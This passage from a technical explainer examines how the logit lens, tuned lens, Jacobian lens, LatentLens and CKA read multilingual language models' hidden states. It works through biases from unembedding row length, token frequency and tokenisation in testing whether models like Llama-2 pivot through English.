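The state has the same length whichever token it is compared with, but the rows differ in length. Suppose the state is (1, 1), the row for *flower* is (2, 1) and the row for *fleur* is (1.2, 1.2). The state points in the same direction as the row for *fleur*, with a cosine of 1, and its cosine with the row for *flower* is only 0.949. But *flower* gets the higher logit, 3 compared with 2.4 for *fleur*. If these are the only two tokens, *flower* gets 65 per cent of the probability.

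A long row magnifies its match with the state, whether that match is positive or negative, so length does not always help a token. For the opposite state, (−1, −1), the logits are −3 and −2.4, and *fleur* leads.

Small differences in the lengths of the unembedding matrix's rows can have large effects on token probabilities. In the largest Llama-2, the rows have an average length of 1.52 with a standard deviation of 0.23, and Wendler and colleagues describe them as lying approximately on a sphere. They report a length of about 90 for the normalised hidden states. At a cosine of 0.1, a row of average length then gives a logit of 13.7. A row one standard deviation longer, at the same cosine, gives a logit of 15.8, which makes its token about eight times as probable as the token with the average-length row.

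To see which languages have the longest rows, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2025) sorted the vocabularies of five models by script in *Language Confusion Gate* and calculated what percentage of each group's tokens were among the 5 per cent with the longest rows. If length were unrelated to script, every entry below would be close to 5.

| Model | Latin script (%) | Chinese and Japanese (%) | Other scripts (%) |
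|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS | 7.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 5.95 | 4.38 | 1.34 |
| Qwen-3-30B-A3B | 5.50 | 6.52 | 0.07 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 5.04 | 0.94 | 2.40 |
| Qwen-3-8B | 4.61 | 10.74 | 0.14 |

Tokens in the other scripts are at the clearest disadvantage. Zhang and colleagues call this group low-resource, but it includes everything from Russian to Thai. In Qwen-3-8B, only about 27 of the group's 19,257 tokens have rows in the longest 5 per cent. Chinese and Japanese tokens have more than twice their expected share of these long rows in Qwen-3-8B, but less than a fifth of it in Gemma-3. The Latin group includes French and German as well as English, so the table cannot show whether row length favours English over either of them.

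Zhang and colleagues studied a fault in finished text, where a model inserts, for example, a Chinese character into a Hebrew sentence. At the points where this could happen in Qwen-3-8B, a token from the wrong language ranked first 57 per cent of the time, but one from the right language was in the top three 99 per cent of the time. Dividing each logit by the length of its row removes the advantage of long rows, and in an example they show, it cleared the wrong-language tokens from the top ten. Row length cannot explain mix-ups between English and Chinese, they note, because both have long rows, or between two languages with short ones. The correction may also change little in the comparison between *flower* and 花 in Llama-2.

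Dividing by length also changes what the scores measure. Row lengths are learned in training and contribute to correct predictions at the last layer. Without them, the scores show which row the state points towards, which is not always the token that the read-out would favour. The division also changes the scale of the scores. In the invented example they are 1.41 for *fleur* and 1.34 for *flower*, which a softmax would turn into 52 and 48 per cent. These probabilities are not informative, though the order of the tokens is.

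The evidence conflicts on whether the most common tokens have the longest rows in the unembedding matrix, and therefore on whether English benefits for this reason. *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space* (2026) found that, early in OLMo-1B's training, row length increased with frequency up to about 10,000 occurrences in a sample of English text but decreased for the most common tokens. *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (2026) reports that in GPT-2, tokens the model is less likely to produce tend to have longer rows. *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers* (2026) cites earlier findings that frequent tokens have shorter vectors than rare ones. Researchers therefore need to check the row lengths for the words they are comparing, which requires only the unembedding matrix.

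### Token frequency

Frequency influences the direction of the rows too. Liu, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *The Direction of Ignorance*, found a vector $d$ in Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Pythia models for which the softmax of $W_U d$ approximates the frequencies of tokens in ordinary text. Any final state, after normalisation, can then be split into a multiple $\lambda d$ and a remainder at right angles to it. The prediction splits in the same way:

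$$P(t \mid \text{context}) \propto p_{\text{freq}}(t)^{\lambda}\, L(t).$$

Here $p_{\text{freq}}(t)$ is the token's frequency, and $L(t)$ is the remainder's contribution to the prediction. Frequency has its full weight at $\lambda = 1$ and none at $\lambda = 0$.

Llama-2's training text contained about 690 times as much English as Chinese. If *flower* and 花 are equally common within their own languages, frequency alone makes *flower* 690 times as probable as 花 when $\lambda$ is 1, and still 3.7 times as probable when $\lambda$ is 0.2.

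In Liu and colleagues' experiments, $\lambda$ was high at the start of a passage and declined as the context became more informative, but it stayed high when they shuffled the tokens. When the context is uninformative, a model tends to predict common tokens, which after English-dominated training are mostly English words and punctuation. If the same were true in the middle layers, any uninformative state there would favour English. But $\lambda$ is defined only for the final state, and much of the evidence suggests that frequency information enters in the later layers.

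In GPT-2, some of the adjustment for word frequency enters during the final normalisation, which adds a fixed vector after rescaling the state. In *Transformer Language Models Handle Word Frequency in Prediction Head*, Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2023) removed this vector and measured the KL divergence between the model's average prediction and the word frequencies of its training text. In the smallest GPT-2, the divergence rose from 0.14 to 0.83. In the largest it rose only to 0.17, so larger models must handle frequency mostly by other means. In BERT, the predecessor of mBERT, the hidden states were almost at right angles to this vector before the model added it, which suggests that they did not yet contain the frequency adjustment.

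The logit lens normally includes the model's final normalisation. In GPT-2, this normalisation adds a bias vector that raises the logits of common words by the same amount at every layer. The effect is absent when a study skips the normalisation. It is also absent in Llama models, because their normalisation has no bias vector.

Further training can change which word frequencies a read-out reflects. When Kobayashi and colleagues trained the smallest GPT-2 on abstracts of machine-learning papers, the correlation between the fixed vector's effect on each word and the word's frequency in the abstracts rose from 0.38 to 0.62. Japanese training could change the unembedding matrix of a model such as Swallow in a similar way. Some of the extra Japanese in its middle-layer readings might then come from the changed matrix, even if the middle layers themselves changed little.

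A lens applied before the last layer misses the adjustments that layer makes. Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, identified individual neurons in the last layer of GPT-2 and Pythia models that raise or lower each token's logit in proportion to the logarithm of its frequency. One neuron in Pythia-410M suppresses common tokens, which the model would otherwise predict too often, and so brings the output closer to the true frequencies.

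Stolfo and colleagues also studied last-layer neurons, in Llama-2-7B and other models, that change the model's confidence but barely affect the ranking of tokens. These neurons lengthen the state in directions that have little effect on the logits. The final normalisation then scales the state down, which shrinks the differences between logits. A reading from before the last layer can therefore have the right token ranked first but with the wrong probability, which is a reason to report ranks as well as probabilities.

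The logit lens's bias towards common tokens may also change abruptly between layers, even if nothing relevant to the prediction has changed. *Not a nuisance but a useful heuristic* (2025) shows that a few coordinates with extreme values in the last hidden state favour common tokens, whose unembedding rows have high values in the same coordinates. Setting these coordinates to zero made the models predict common tokens less often. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* reports that extreme coordinates are unevenly distributed across layers. In Pythia 12B, two of them first appear at layer 4.

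If frequency information mostly arrives late, early logit lens readings should contain too few common tokens. Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2025), in *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, found this by comparing the logit lens with the tuned lens on English text. According to the tuned lens, more than 75 per cent of the top predictions after the first layer of Pythia-6.9B were among the ten most common tokens, compared with 33 per cent of the final predictions. The logit lens greatly underestimated common tokens in the early layers. In models like these, the missing frequency information would make common English words appear less often in early readings, so it is a poor explanation for English leading there.

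### Words without a token of their own

The logit lens can return only tokens from the model's vocabulary, and not every word has its own token. In Wendler and colleagues' word lists, all the Chinese words and their English equivalents were single tokens, but most of the German and Russian words were not.

If a word has its own token, training could fit that token's row of the unembedding matrix to that word alone. If the tokeniser splits the Russian word for flower, цветок, the word shares its first fragment's row with every other word that starts with the same fragment. That row cannot point strongly towards the concept of a flower, because it also has to work for unrelated words. A middle-layer state equally close to every language would therefore decode more easily into a language with whole-word tokens.

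This effect cannot be the whole explanation. In the Chinese tests, both languages had whole-word tokens, yet English still came first in the translation and cloze tasks. The Estonian repetition task also showed that a lack of whole-word tokens does not guarantee a long English phase.

The researchers excluded words that begin like their English equivalents. This left about half as many French words as Russian ones, probably because French shares more word beginnings with English. The French list therefore under-represents words that resemble English, and the results may not hold for those words.

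Languages with non-Latin scripts raise a further problem, because the logit lens may decode a model's middle layers to romanized versions of their words. In *RomanLens*, Saji, Husain and colleagues (2025) asked Llama-2-7B to translate the French word *porte* ("door") into Hindi. The answer is दरवाज़ा, or *darwaza* in Latin letters. Between layers 20 and 29, fragments such as "w" and "aza" occasionally appeared before the Hindi characters did.

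They then tested Gemma-2-9B on Hindi, Gujarati, Tamil, Telugu, Malayalam, Georgian and Chinese, and counted a romanised fragment whenever its probability exceeded 0.1 in one of the last ten layers. Such fragments appeared in every language except Chinese. They were rare at the first token of an answer, appearing in at most 1 per cent of cases at any layer, and more common at the last token, where the share reached about 20 per cent in most languages.

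Romanised fragments are easy to mistake for English. Under Wendler and colleagues' counting rule, a single "b" or "s" can count as the start of *brother* or *sun*, but the Hindi words, *bhaee* and *sooraj* in Saji and colleagues' romanisation, begin with the same letters. The Llama-2 study is fairly safe from this error because it looked only at first tokens and did not include Hindi. Methods that score whole words or run a language identifier over decoded text are more likely to make it.

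Script also affects the layer at which a language seems to appear. When Saji and colleagues asked for translations in romanised form, the target words emerged one or two layers earlier than in the native script. The language and the meaning were the same, so a difference of a layer or two between languages may reflect how they are written. Logit lens readings are even harder to interpret when the tokeniser splits single characters into several bytes.

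### Controls for a lens reading

Several checks need only the model's weights and some extra lens readings. To test the effect of row length, researchers can rank the candidate words by cosine as well as by logit. If English leads in both rankings, its lead does not depend on longer rows. To test the effect of vocabulary, they can repeat the analysis using only words that are single tokens in both languages. This may leave very few words. In Wendler and colleagues' repetition task, it would leave 45 German, 31 French and 15 Russian words.

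Subtracting the average prediction tests for a preference that is the same on every prompt. In an invented example, *flower* has a logit of 9 after *fleur*, and 花 has 7. On prompts about other words, at the same layer and position, their averages are 4 and 1. The prompt has therefore raised *flower* by 5 and 花 by 6, so *flower* leads by 2 only because its average is higher. Subtraction removes constant errors, such as the average contribution of the omitted layers, but not the effect of row length, because a longer row also magnifies the rise.

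The average has to come from suitable prompts. If the other prompts also call for Chinese answers, and all of them make English tokens more likely in the middle layers, subtracting their average removes that increase along with the bias. The result can still show whether the state represents a flower, but not whether the model has an English phase.

The scores of unrelated English words on the same prompt provide a baseline. If *table* and *river* rise along with *flower* after *fleur*, the hidden state or the read-out favours English in general. If only *flower* rises, the effect is specific to the meaning. The unrelated words should have about the same frequency and unembedding row length as *flower*, and judging 花 requires a matching set of Chinese words.

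Qian and Scherrer (2026), in *Language Defaults Before Content*, used a baseline of this kind on a small Gemma-3 model. They summed the lens probabilities of function words found only in English, which carry no information about a sentence's content. This total rose from 0.012 to 0.47 in the middle of the network. The total for all Latin-script tokens was already about 0.50 in the early layers and stayed flat there. A researcher who used Latin script as a proxy for English would therefore have reported English long before English words appeared.

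This general English matters most when a study does not track a known answer. Bayazit and colleagues found substantially more English when they used the logit lens to generate free continuations of exam questions than when they scored only the known translations of a word. The tasks differed, so the comparison is not exact, but it suggests that much of the English in open-ended readings has little to do with the answer.

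Frequency is the hardest factor to control for. A common Chinese character has to be matched with an English word that is equally common in the training text, and if that text is mostly English, the match will be a fairly rare word. A practical compromise would be to compare words only within frequency bands like those of Gupta and colleagues, who grouped tokens into the ten most common, the next 90, the next 900 and the rest. However, their counts come from English Wikipedia, and a multilingual study would need counts from text with the same mixture of languages as the model's training data. Another option is to remove the hidden state's component along Liu and colleagues' frequency direction before decoding. They fitted this direction without using any hidden states and tested it only on final ones, so it may not isolate frequency in the middle layers.

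### What bias leaves unexplained

A fixed preference for English tokens could make English words more likely in general, but it could not select *flower* after *fleur* and *snow* after *neige*. The correct English word ranked highest in the middle layers of Llama-2, so the hidden states in those layers must contain the word's meaning. The preference can explain at most why the lens decodes that meaning into English.

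The unembedding matrix's row lengths and the vocabulary are the same at every layer, so they alone cannot explain why English tokens become more probable in the middle layers and less probable near the end. They could produce this pattern if the middle layers supplied a concept and the last layers supplied the language, which is very close to Wendler and colleagues' account. A read-out preference for English and an English-leaning concept space may therefore be two descriptions of the same geometry, and lens readings alone cannot distinguish them.

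Row length explains the readings from Qwen-3-8B poorly. Chinese and Japanese tokens, but not Latin-script ones, are heavily over-represented among the model's longest rows, yet Tamo and colleagues found English, not Chinese, at most of its layers. The table covers only the longest 5 per cent of rows, so English could still have a subtler advantage.

How well English scores also depends on the model. Bayazit and colleagues applied Wendler and colleagues' scoring method to Llama-2-7B, Aya-23-8B and Apertus-8B, the most multilingual of the three. English was a strong competitor in Llama-2, weaker in Aya and weaker still in Apertus. However, each model has its own unembedding matrix, so the difference could come from the read-out as well as from the middle layers.

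Qian and Scherrer's evidence does not depend on decoding a middle state. They took the state at the end of a prompt that asked for an English translation and copied it into a run with a different target language. From about layer 16 of 34, the output usually switched to English, and a state from an unrelated sentence worked as well as one from the same sentence. The later layers must therefore respond to an English signal in the state that is independent of the sentence's content. But the copied states came from prompts that asked for English, so the experiment does not show that the same signal is present when a model translates into Chinese.

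## What the tuned lens corrects and what it can erase

The logit lens decodes every layer with a matrix that was trained to decode the last layer. The tuned lens, which Belrose and colleagues introduced in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, keeps this matrix but first applies a learned map for each layer that converts its hidden states into the last layer's coordinates. It predicts a model's output from earlier layers much better than the logit lens does. However, it may hide evidence of a pivot language, because a map that learns to predict French answers from middle-layer states may turn an English intermediate step into French.

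### Drift between layers

To see how hidden states change with depth, Belrose and colleagues computed a covariance matrix for each layer of Pythia 12B. This matrix records how widely each coordinate varies over a large sample of text and which coordinates vary together. They compared the matrices $C_1$ and $C_2$ of two layers with a cosine,

$$\frac{\langle C_1, C_2 \rangle_F}{\lVert C_1 \rVert_F \, \lVert C_2 \rVert_F},$$

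where the numerator is the sum of the products of matching entries. The score is 1 if the two layers have the same pattern of variation, whatever its overall size. It fell steadily as the layers got further apart, and the last layer often differed sharply from those before it. This is representational drift. The two extreme coordinates that appear at layer 4 dominated the comparison at first, but the drift was still there after the researchers removed them.

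An extreme coordinate can make the logit lens rank the wrong token first. In an invented example, a middle-layer state is (4, 50). The first coordinate marks the concept of a flower, and the second is large because a later layer uses it. The unembedding row for *flower* is (1, 0) and the row for *the* is (0, 0.1), so the logits are 4 and 5 and the lens ranks *the* first. If later layers usually reduce the second coordinate to about 10, the logit for *the* falls to about 1 and the model predicts *flower*. Multiplying the second coordinate by 0.2 before the read-out would correct the error. A huge coordinate also makes the vector long, so normalisation shrinks the other coordinates.

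### Fitting the map

The tuned lens for layer $l$ is

$$\text{TunedLens}_l(h) = \text{LogitLens}(A_l h + b_l).$$

The matrix $A_l$ can rescale, rotate and mix coordinates, which deals with drift. The vector $b_l$ is the same for every prompt and can supply the average contribution of the layers that the lens skips. Training adjusts both to minimise

$$\mathbb{E}\big[D_{KL}(p \,\|\, \text{TunedLens}_l(h_l))\big],$$

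where $p$ is the model's own final prediction at that position and the average is over many texts. The model's weights stay fixed. Because the target is the model's prediction and not the word that actually came next, the lens gains nothing by learning facts about the text that the model itself does not use.

Belrose and colleagues initialized each map to the identity, with $A_l = I$ and $b_l = 0$, so the tuned lens began as the logit lens. They then trained it for 250 steps of 262,144 tokens each, about 66 million tokens in total. Training a full set of maps took under an hour on a machine with eight GPUs.

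The maps are large. For the biggest Llama-2, each $A_l$ would have 67 million entries, and 80 layers would need 5.4 billion. Pettyjohn, Sakarvadia and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Hidden States at Scale*, reduced this by training only a low-rank change to the identity,

$$A_l = I + \tfrac{\alpha}{r} B_l C_l,$$

where $B_l$ has $r$ columns, $C_l$ has $r$ rows and $\alpha$ is a fixed scale. With $r = 64$, a map for the biggest Llama-2 would have about 1.6 per cent as many parameters.

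Researchers usually check a tuned lens by measuring its KL divergence from the model's final prediction on new text at each layer. For a multilingual model, they should calculate this separately for each language, since a good average can hide a poor fit in one language, such as Hindi. Even when the fit is good, individual readings are uncertain. On the smallest GPT-2, Pettyjohn and colleagues compared an ordinary tuned lens with a version at $r = 384$, which has about as many parameters. The two matched the final prediction about equally well, with average divergences of 0.543 and 0.539, but their top tokens agreed only 79 per cent of the time. At $r = 64$, agreement at the first layer was 57 per cent. A claim that depends on the language of the top token should therefore hold for several separately trained lenses.

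### Results from 2023

Belrose and colleagues tested the tuned lens on models with up to 20 billion parameters, mainly by measuring its perplexity. A perplexity of 20 means the predictions are as uncertain, on average, as an even choice among 20 tokens. The tuned lens had much lower perplexity than the logit lens across the models and layers they tested, including BLOOM and GPT-Neo, where the logit lens had failed. It also sharply reduced the logit lens's average bias of 4 to 5 bits in GPT-Neo-2.7B.

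The maps worked fairly well on layers other than their own, especially nearby ones. In Pythia 12B, using another layer's map reduced accuracy less when the two layers had similar covariances (a rank correlation of −0.78). This supports the idea that the maps correct for drift. Maps from one model also worked on a fine-tuned version of it. When applied to Vicuna 13B, a chat model built from LLaMA 13B, a lens trained on LLaMA had a divergence on general text at most 0.3 bits per byte higher than one trained on Vicuna itself. This result may not extend to reusing Llama-2's maps for Swallow, because chat training changes a model much less than training it on a new main language.

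The researchers also tested whether the lens depends on the same features of the hidden state as the model does. They searched for the directions that most changed the lens's output when the state's component along them was set to its average value, then made the same change inside the model. At layer 18 of Pythia 410M, the effects on the lens and on the model had a rank correlation of 0.89, and no direction had a large effect on the lens but a small one on the model.

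A second test, on Pythia 160M, replaced the hidden state's components along the ten most influential directions with those from another text. The resulting change in the lens's output was more similar to the change in the model's output for the tuned lens than for the logit lens.

These tests help guard against a lens that relies on irrelevant features, but they do not show that the word it displays is a step in the model's processing. A direction that indicates French output would pass both tests because it affects the output of both the lens and the model. It could still make the lens display *fleur* at a layer where the model represents no French word.

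Tuning does not always stop the lens from returning the input token. In *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?*, Paulo, Marshall and Belrose (2024) fitted tuned lenses to the recurrent networks Mamba and RWKV and again found lower perplexity than with the logit lens. But in Mamba, which uses the same matrix to embed tokens and to predict them, the tuned lens still decoded the early layers to the input token.

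### How an English step can disappear

Wendler and colleagues decided against using the tuned lens in their study of Llama-2. They were looking for intermediate states that decode to English when the model's output is not English, and the tuned lens learns to map those states to the non-English prediction. They wrote that its training would "optimize away" the signal they were looking for.

An invented example with two coordinates shows how this could happen. The first coordinate represents the concept of a flower, and the second is 1 if the answer should be in French and 0 if it should be in English. The unembedding row for *flower* is (1, 0) and the row for *fleur* is (0, 1). If we again ignore normalisation, a middle-layer state of (4, 1) has logits of 4 and 1, so the logit lens gives *flower* a probability of 95 per cent.

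Suppose that the model's final prediction is *fleur* with 98 per cent. The divergence between the two is about 4.2 bits, and training can remove all of it with

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -4 \\ 0 & 4 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad A\begin{pmatrix} 4 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 \\ 4 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad A\begin{pmatrix} 4 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 4 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The tuned lens now gives *fleur* 98 per cent. A low-rank lens would not prevent this, because $A - I$ has rank 1. The map leaves the state for English output, (4, 0), unchanged, so it does not change the lens's predictions on English text.

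The map can favour the word in the target language without learning a separate translation for every word. The concept of a flower can add 4 to the logits of both *flower* and *fleur*, while the target language adds 2 to the logit of every French word for French output or subtracts 2 for English output. For French output, the logits are then 6 for *fleur*, 4 for *flower*, 2 for *neige* and 0 for *snow*, and *fleur* gets 86 per cent of the probability. For English output, *flower* gets 86 per cent.

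A French reading from a tuned lens therefore shows that the meaning and the target language can both be recovered from the state, but not that English was absent. The example also does not show that the model had an English step for the lens to erase. The first coordinate could be a language-neutral concept that the logit lens decodes as *flower* only because that row is nearest, in which case the tuned lens has corrected an artefact. The numbers are the same under both explanations, so comparing the two lenses cannot determine which one is misleading.

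The tuned lens can preserve some information that differs from the model's final output. Earlier research found that when the examples in a prompt have wrong answers, a model's middle layers can give better answers than its last layer. Belrose and colleagues reproduced this with the tuned lens on BLOOM and GPT-Neo, where performance peaked at an early layer and then fell to chance.

*Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) reports a similar result for sequences from an artificial random process whose true probabilities are known. Tuned-lens readings from the intermediate layers came closer to those probabilities than the model's final output did. The paper suggests that patterns learned in pretraining may shift the later layers' predictions away from the true probabilities.

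These cases probably differ from an English detour in how regular the later change is. A tuned lens can learn to predict a change that later layers make regularly in its training text. If a model regularly goes from English to French when it writes French, a lens trained on enough French text can learn to skip the English step. Artificial random sequences and prompts with wrong examples are unusual, so the lens has had little chance to learn what later layers do with them.

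Recent work on other lenses raises the same concern. Pettyjohn and colleagues cite Anthropic researchers' observation that tuned lenses can "skip ahead" past intermediate representations. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, says the tuned lens skips intermediate steps more aggressively than the logit lens.

### The choice of training text

The text used to train a tuned lens partly determines which languages appear in its output. In the invented example, the second coordinate is 0 in every English state, so training a lens only on English text would not change how the map treats that coordinate. The lens would still decode (4, 1) as *flower*, and any English step would remain visible. But its corrections for drift would also be based only on English states, and they might work poorly on French or Hindi states.

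A large English majority in the lens's training text can instead bias its readings towards English. If the middle-layer state does not yet indicate the output language, the lens does best by following the language proportions in that text, so with 90 per cent English it would give English about 90 per cent of the probability. This weakens what would otherwise be the tuned lens's strongest evidence, an English reading that remains even though training rewards the lens for predicting French.

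Belrose and colleagues trained the tuned lens for BLOOM on the Pile, a mostly English text collection, because BLOOM's own validation text was not public. Their BLOOM results are therefore weak evidence about how well the lens works in languages other than English.

Bayazit and colleagues instead trained their tuned lens on web text in 27 languages, taking examples from each language in turn and discarding the surplus from the larger ones. On the same multilingual prompts, the tuned lens gave more probability to the languages of the task than the logit lens did. They suspect that the tuned lens partly replaces intermediate evidence with the final language. They also list the training text among the choices that could shift their results.

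Even when its training text is balanced across languages, a lens can learn to rely on signs of the input language. In ordinary French text, the input and the next word are both French, so a lens can predict French words from any sign of French in the state. In the prompt that asks for the Chinese translation of *fleur*, such a lens could decode *fleur* even if the model is not preparing a French word. Including translation prompts in the training text would teach the lens to separate the input and output languages, but it would also teach it to skip any English step between them.

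The most direct check is to train one lens on English text and another on text balanced across languages, then compare them on the same prompts. If only the balanced lens shows the target language, the reading depends on its training on non-English text.

### Correcting only the average

The matrix $A_l$ is what lets the tuned lens treat French and English output differently. Leaving it out gives a simpler lens, which Belrose and colleagues describe as a first step towards the full one:

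$$\text{LogitLens}(h + b_l).$$

In the example, if half the training text calls for *fleur* and half for *flower*, the best constant adds 3.5 to the logit of *fleur* relative to *flower*. The logit of *fleur* minus that of *flower* then rises from −3 to 0.5 on the French prompt and from −4 to −0.5 on the English one. The lens now gives the correct word a probability of 62 per cent on both prompts, compared with 98 per cent with the full map.

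The two prompts differed by 1 before the correction and still do after it, whereas the full map increased the difference to 8. Apart from the effect of normalisation, adding a constant cannot exaggerate the difference between prompts. It can still hide an English detour, as it did here, and so can subtracting the average prediction. The absolute level of English in the bias-only lens's readings therefore means little, and the lens is best used to compare prompts, for instance to test whether English is stronger when the source word is Russian than when it is French.

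### A test on images

In one recent comparison, tuning mostly made the readings worse. *LATENTLENS* (Krojer, Nayak and colleagues, 2026) compares the logit lens and the tuned lens with a new method, LatentLens, on language models that process images. In these models, an image encoder turns each patch of a picture into a vector, and a small network converts the vector into a form that the language model can process like a token. Each method decoded the hidden states at these positions into words. A patch counted as interpretable if GPT-5 judged that any of the top five words described it or something related to it. The table gives the percentage of interpretable patches, averaged over layers.

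| Language model and image encoder | LatentLens | Logit lens | Tuned lens |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-7B, CLIP | 72.3 | 34.3 | 25.2 |
| Qwen2-7B, SigLIP | 74.3 | 10.8 | 7.4 |
| Llama-3-8B, DINOv2 | 77.4 | 7.2 | 6.4 |
| Llama-3-8B, SigLIP | 62.3 | 7.1 | 8.9 |

With OLMo, tuning helped in the early layers, but from layer 24 onwards the tuned lens scored 31 to 44 percentage points below the logit lens.

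The choice of target may explain this. Training scored the captioning models only on their predictions of the caption's words, so their predictions at image positions didn't have to be sensible. A lens that imitates the final output there won't necessarily name what the patch shows. Overfitting could also have contributed, because the researchers trained each map, with millions of parameters, on about 1.15 million image tokens. Text positions are different because a language model's predictions there are meaningful. But the comparison shows that a lens can get closer to the final output and still lose information about what the state represents.

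### Lenses that do not learn to match the output

LatentLens does not use the unembedding matrix. Krojer and colleagues ran about three million short image descriptions through each language model and stored the hidden states of their words at eight layers. To interpret a new state, they found the stored states most similar to it by cosine similarity and returned the words and sentences they came from. For one patch of a picture of written text, LatentLens returned *couch* and the logit lens returned *potato*, a likely next word. Across 15 models, LatentLens made 68 per cent of image patches interpretable, compared with 24 per cent for the logit lens.

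This method would have a different bias if it were used to test for a pivot language. It can return only languages in its stored collection, so a collection of English captions would make every state look English. A fair test would need the same number of parallel sentences in each language and would compare how often each language appears among the nearest neighbours. Even then, the result would show which language's states are closest, not which words the model could produce.

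The Jacobian lens keeps the unembedding matrix but replaces the trained map with an average of the model's own behaviour. It comes from *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which Anthropic published in July 2026. A Jacobian is a matrix of derivatives that records how much each coordinate of one vector changes in response to a small change in each coordinate of another. As *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) sets it out, the lens averages the Jacobians from a state at position $t$ to the final states at $t$ and all later positions $t'$, over many prompts $x$:

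$$J_l = \mathbb{E}_{t,\,t' \ge t,\,x}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{l,t}}\right], \qquad \text{JacobianLens}(h) = \text{softmax}(W_U \, \text{Norm}(J_l h)).$$

The lens is not trained to match a final prediction. According to *U-Space* (2026), averaging over ordinary contexts makes the result reflect a model's general tendency to express a concept rather than the concept's role in one prompt.

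The Jacobian lens is still directed towards the output. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (2026) analyses its readings as an average over anticipated outputs and relates the lens to the best linear read-out of those outputs. *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (2026) points out that the lens also has its own approximation error, because the average of many Jacobians need not resemble any of them.

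The Jacobian lens also depends on the choice of text. Suppose each unit of the concept of a flower adds 1 to the logit of *flower* when a model is writing English, and 1 to the logit of *fleur* when it is writing French. If 90 per cent of the prompts are English and the rest are French, the lens averages these effects to 0.9 for *flower* and 0.1 for *fleur*. A state with 4 units then has logits of 3.6 and 0.4 from the concept alone, which gives *flower* 96 per cent of the probability shared between the two words. With 90 per cent French prompts, the lens would decode the same state as *fleur*. A multilingual study that uses this lens therefore has to report its mixture of prompts, just as a study with a tuned lens has to report its training text.

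### When to report both lenses

The tuned lens alone is enough to measure how early a model's final answer becomes predictable. Testing whether a state already matches the model's output format requires only the logit lens. *Beyond the Training Horizon* (2026) uses the logit lens for this test because it needs no extra training, and adds interventions to find out whether the model uses what the lens decodes.

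A claim about the language of the middle layers needs results from both lenses, along with the tuned lens's training text and how well it fits each language. When the target language is French, and the logit lens shows English but the tuned lens shows French at the same layer, French is recoverable there and the hidden state is also close to English words under the model's own unembedding. This is consistent with a pivot through English, but also with a shared representation that lies closest to English. If the logit lens shows no clear word, as in the first half of the largest Llama-2's layers, and the tuned lens shows French, then the answer is recoverable earlier than the logit lens results indicated, but this isn't evidence against an English step.

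If both lenses show English, and the tuned lens was trained on enough non-English text, that is stronger evidence that the hidden state does not yet contain the target language in a form an affine map can recover. If both show French from the first layer that gives a clear reading, there is little sign of an English step at that position. The model could still have processed the word through English at an earlier position, such as the source word's, and passed on only the result.

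## Comparing two sets of representations with CKA

A lens maps one hidden state to words, so its readings depend on that mapping. Centred kernel alignment (CKA) does not use the vocabulary. It measures how similarly the model arranges the same sentences in two languages, such as whether sentences that are close together in English are also close together in French.

Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019) introduced CKA as a measure for neural networks in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*. They wanted to compare separately trained networks, where the third coordinate in one is unrelated to the third in the other. Researchers have since used CKA to compare languages inside a single model, where the coordinates do correspond. CKA ignores that correspondence, which limits what it can show about whether the languages share a code.

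### From sentences to a score

We start with $n$ parallel sentences in English and French and pool the hidden states of each sentence into one vector. The English vectors form the rows of a matrix $X$, and the French vectors form the rows of $Y$ in the same order. For the 1,012 test segments of FLORES+ and the smallest Llama-2, each matrix has 1,012 rows and 4,096 columns.

The next step is centring. In each language separately, subtract the average vector from every sentence's vector, so that the new average is zero.

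CKA then takes the dot product of every pair of sentence vectors within each language, but not across languages. This gives two $n \times n$ tables of similarities, $K = XX^\top$ for English and $L = YY^\top$ for French. The entry $K_{ij}$ is high if the vectors for English sentences $i$ and $j$ differ from the English average in the same direction.

Finally, treat each table as one long list of numbers and compute the cosine between the two lists:

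$$\text{CKA}(X, Y) = \frac{\sum_{i,j} K_{ij} L_{ij}}{\lVert K \rVert_F \, \lVert L \rVert_F} = \frac{\lVert Y^\top X \rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^\top X \rVert_F \, \lVert Y^\top Y \rVert_F}.$$

The second form computes the same score from products between coordinates, which is faster when there are more sentences than coordinates. Its numerator is a sum of squares, so the score can't be negative.

A kernel is a function that scores the similarity of two items. The version above uses the dot product and is called linear CKA. Another common choice is the RBF kernel, which decreases as two items get farther apart and has a width setting that controls how much small distances matter. Kornblith and colleagues found that the two kernels gave similar results in most of their experiments.

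### A rotated copy gets a perfect score

Suppose that three English sentences have the vectors (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, −1), and that the French vectors are the same ones rotated by 90 degrees: (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (1, −1). Both sets already have an average of zero, and both give the same table:

$$K = L = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & -1 \\ 0 & 1 & -1 \\ -1 & -1 & 2 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The squares of the entries add up to 10, so CKA is 10/10 = 1.

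Yet every English vector is at right angles to its translation's vector, and retrieval by cosine returns the wrong French sentence every time. The closest French vector to the first English one is the third, with a cosine of 0.71. The closest to the second is the first, and the closest to the third is the second.

A later layer would have the same problem. A neuron that responds whenever the first coordinate is positive would respond only to the first sentence in English and only to the third in French. The model could still process both languages correctly if it had separate components for French, or if some layer rotated the French vectors back, but a CKA of 1 does not show that either exists.

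Centring also makes CKA insensitive to constant offsets. Adding (10, 0) to all the French vectors would move French to another region of the space without changing the score. If the language part in Schut and colleagues' sum is the same for every sentence, centring removes it, and the score doesn't depend on its size. Such an offset may have no effect on some later layers, but it may help determine the output language in others.

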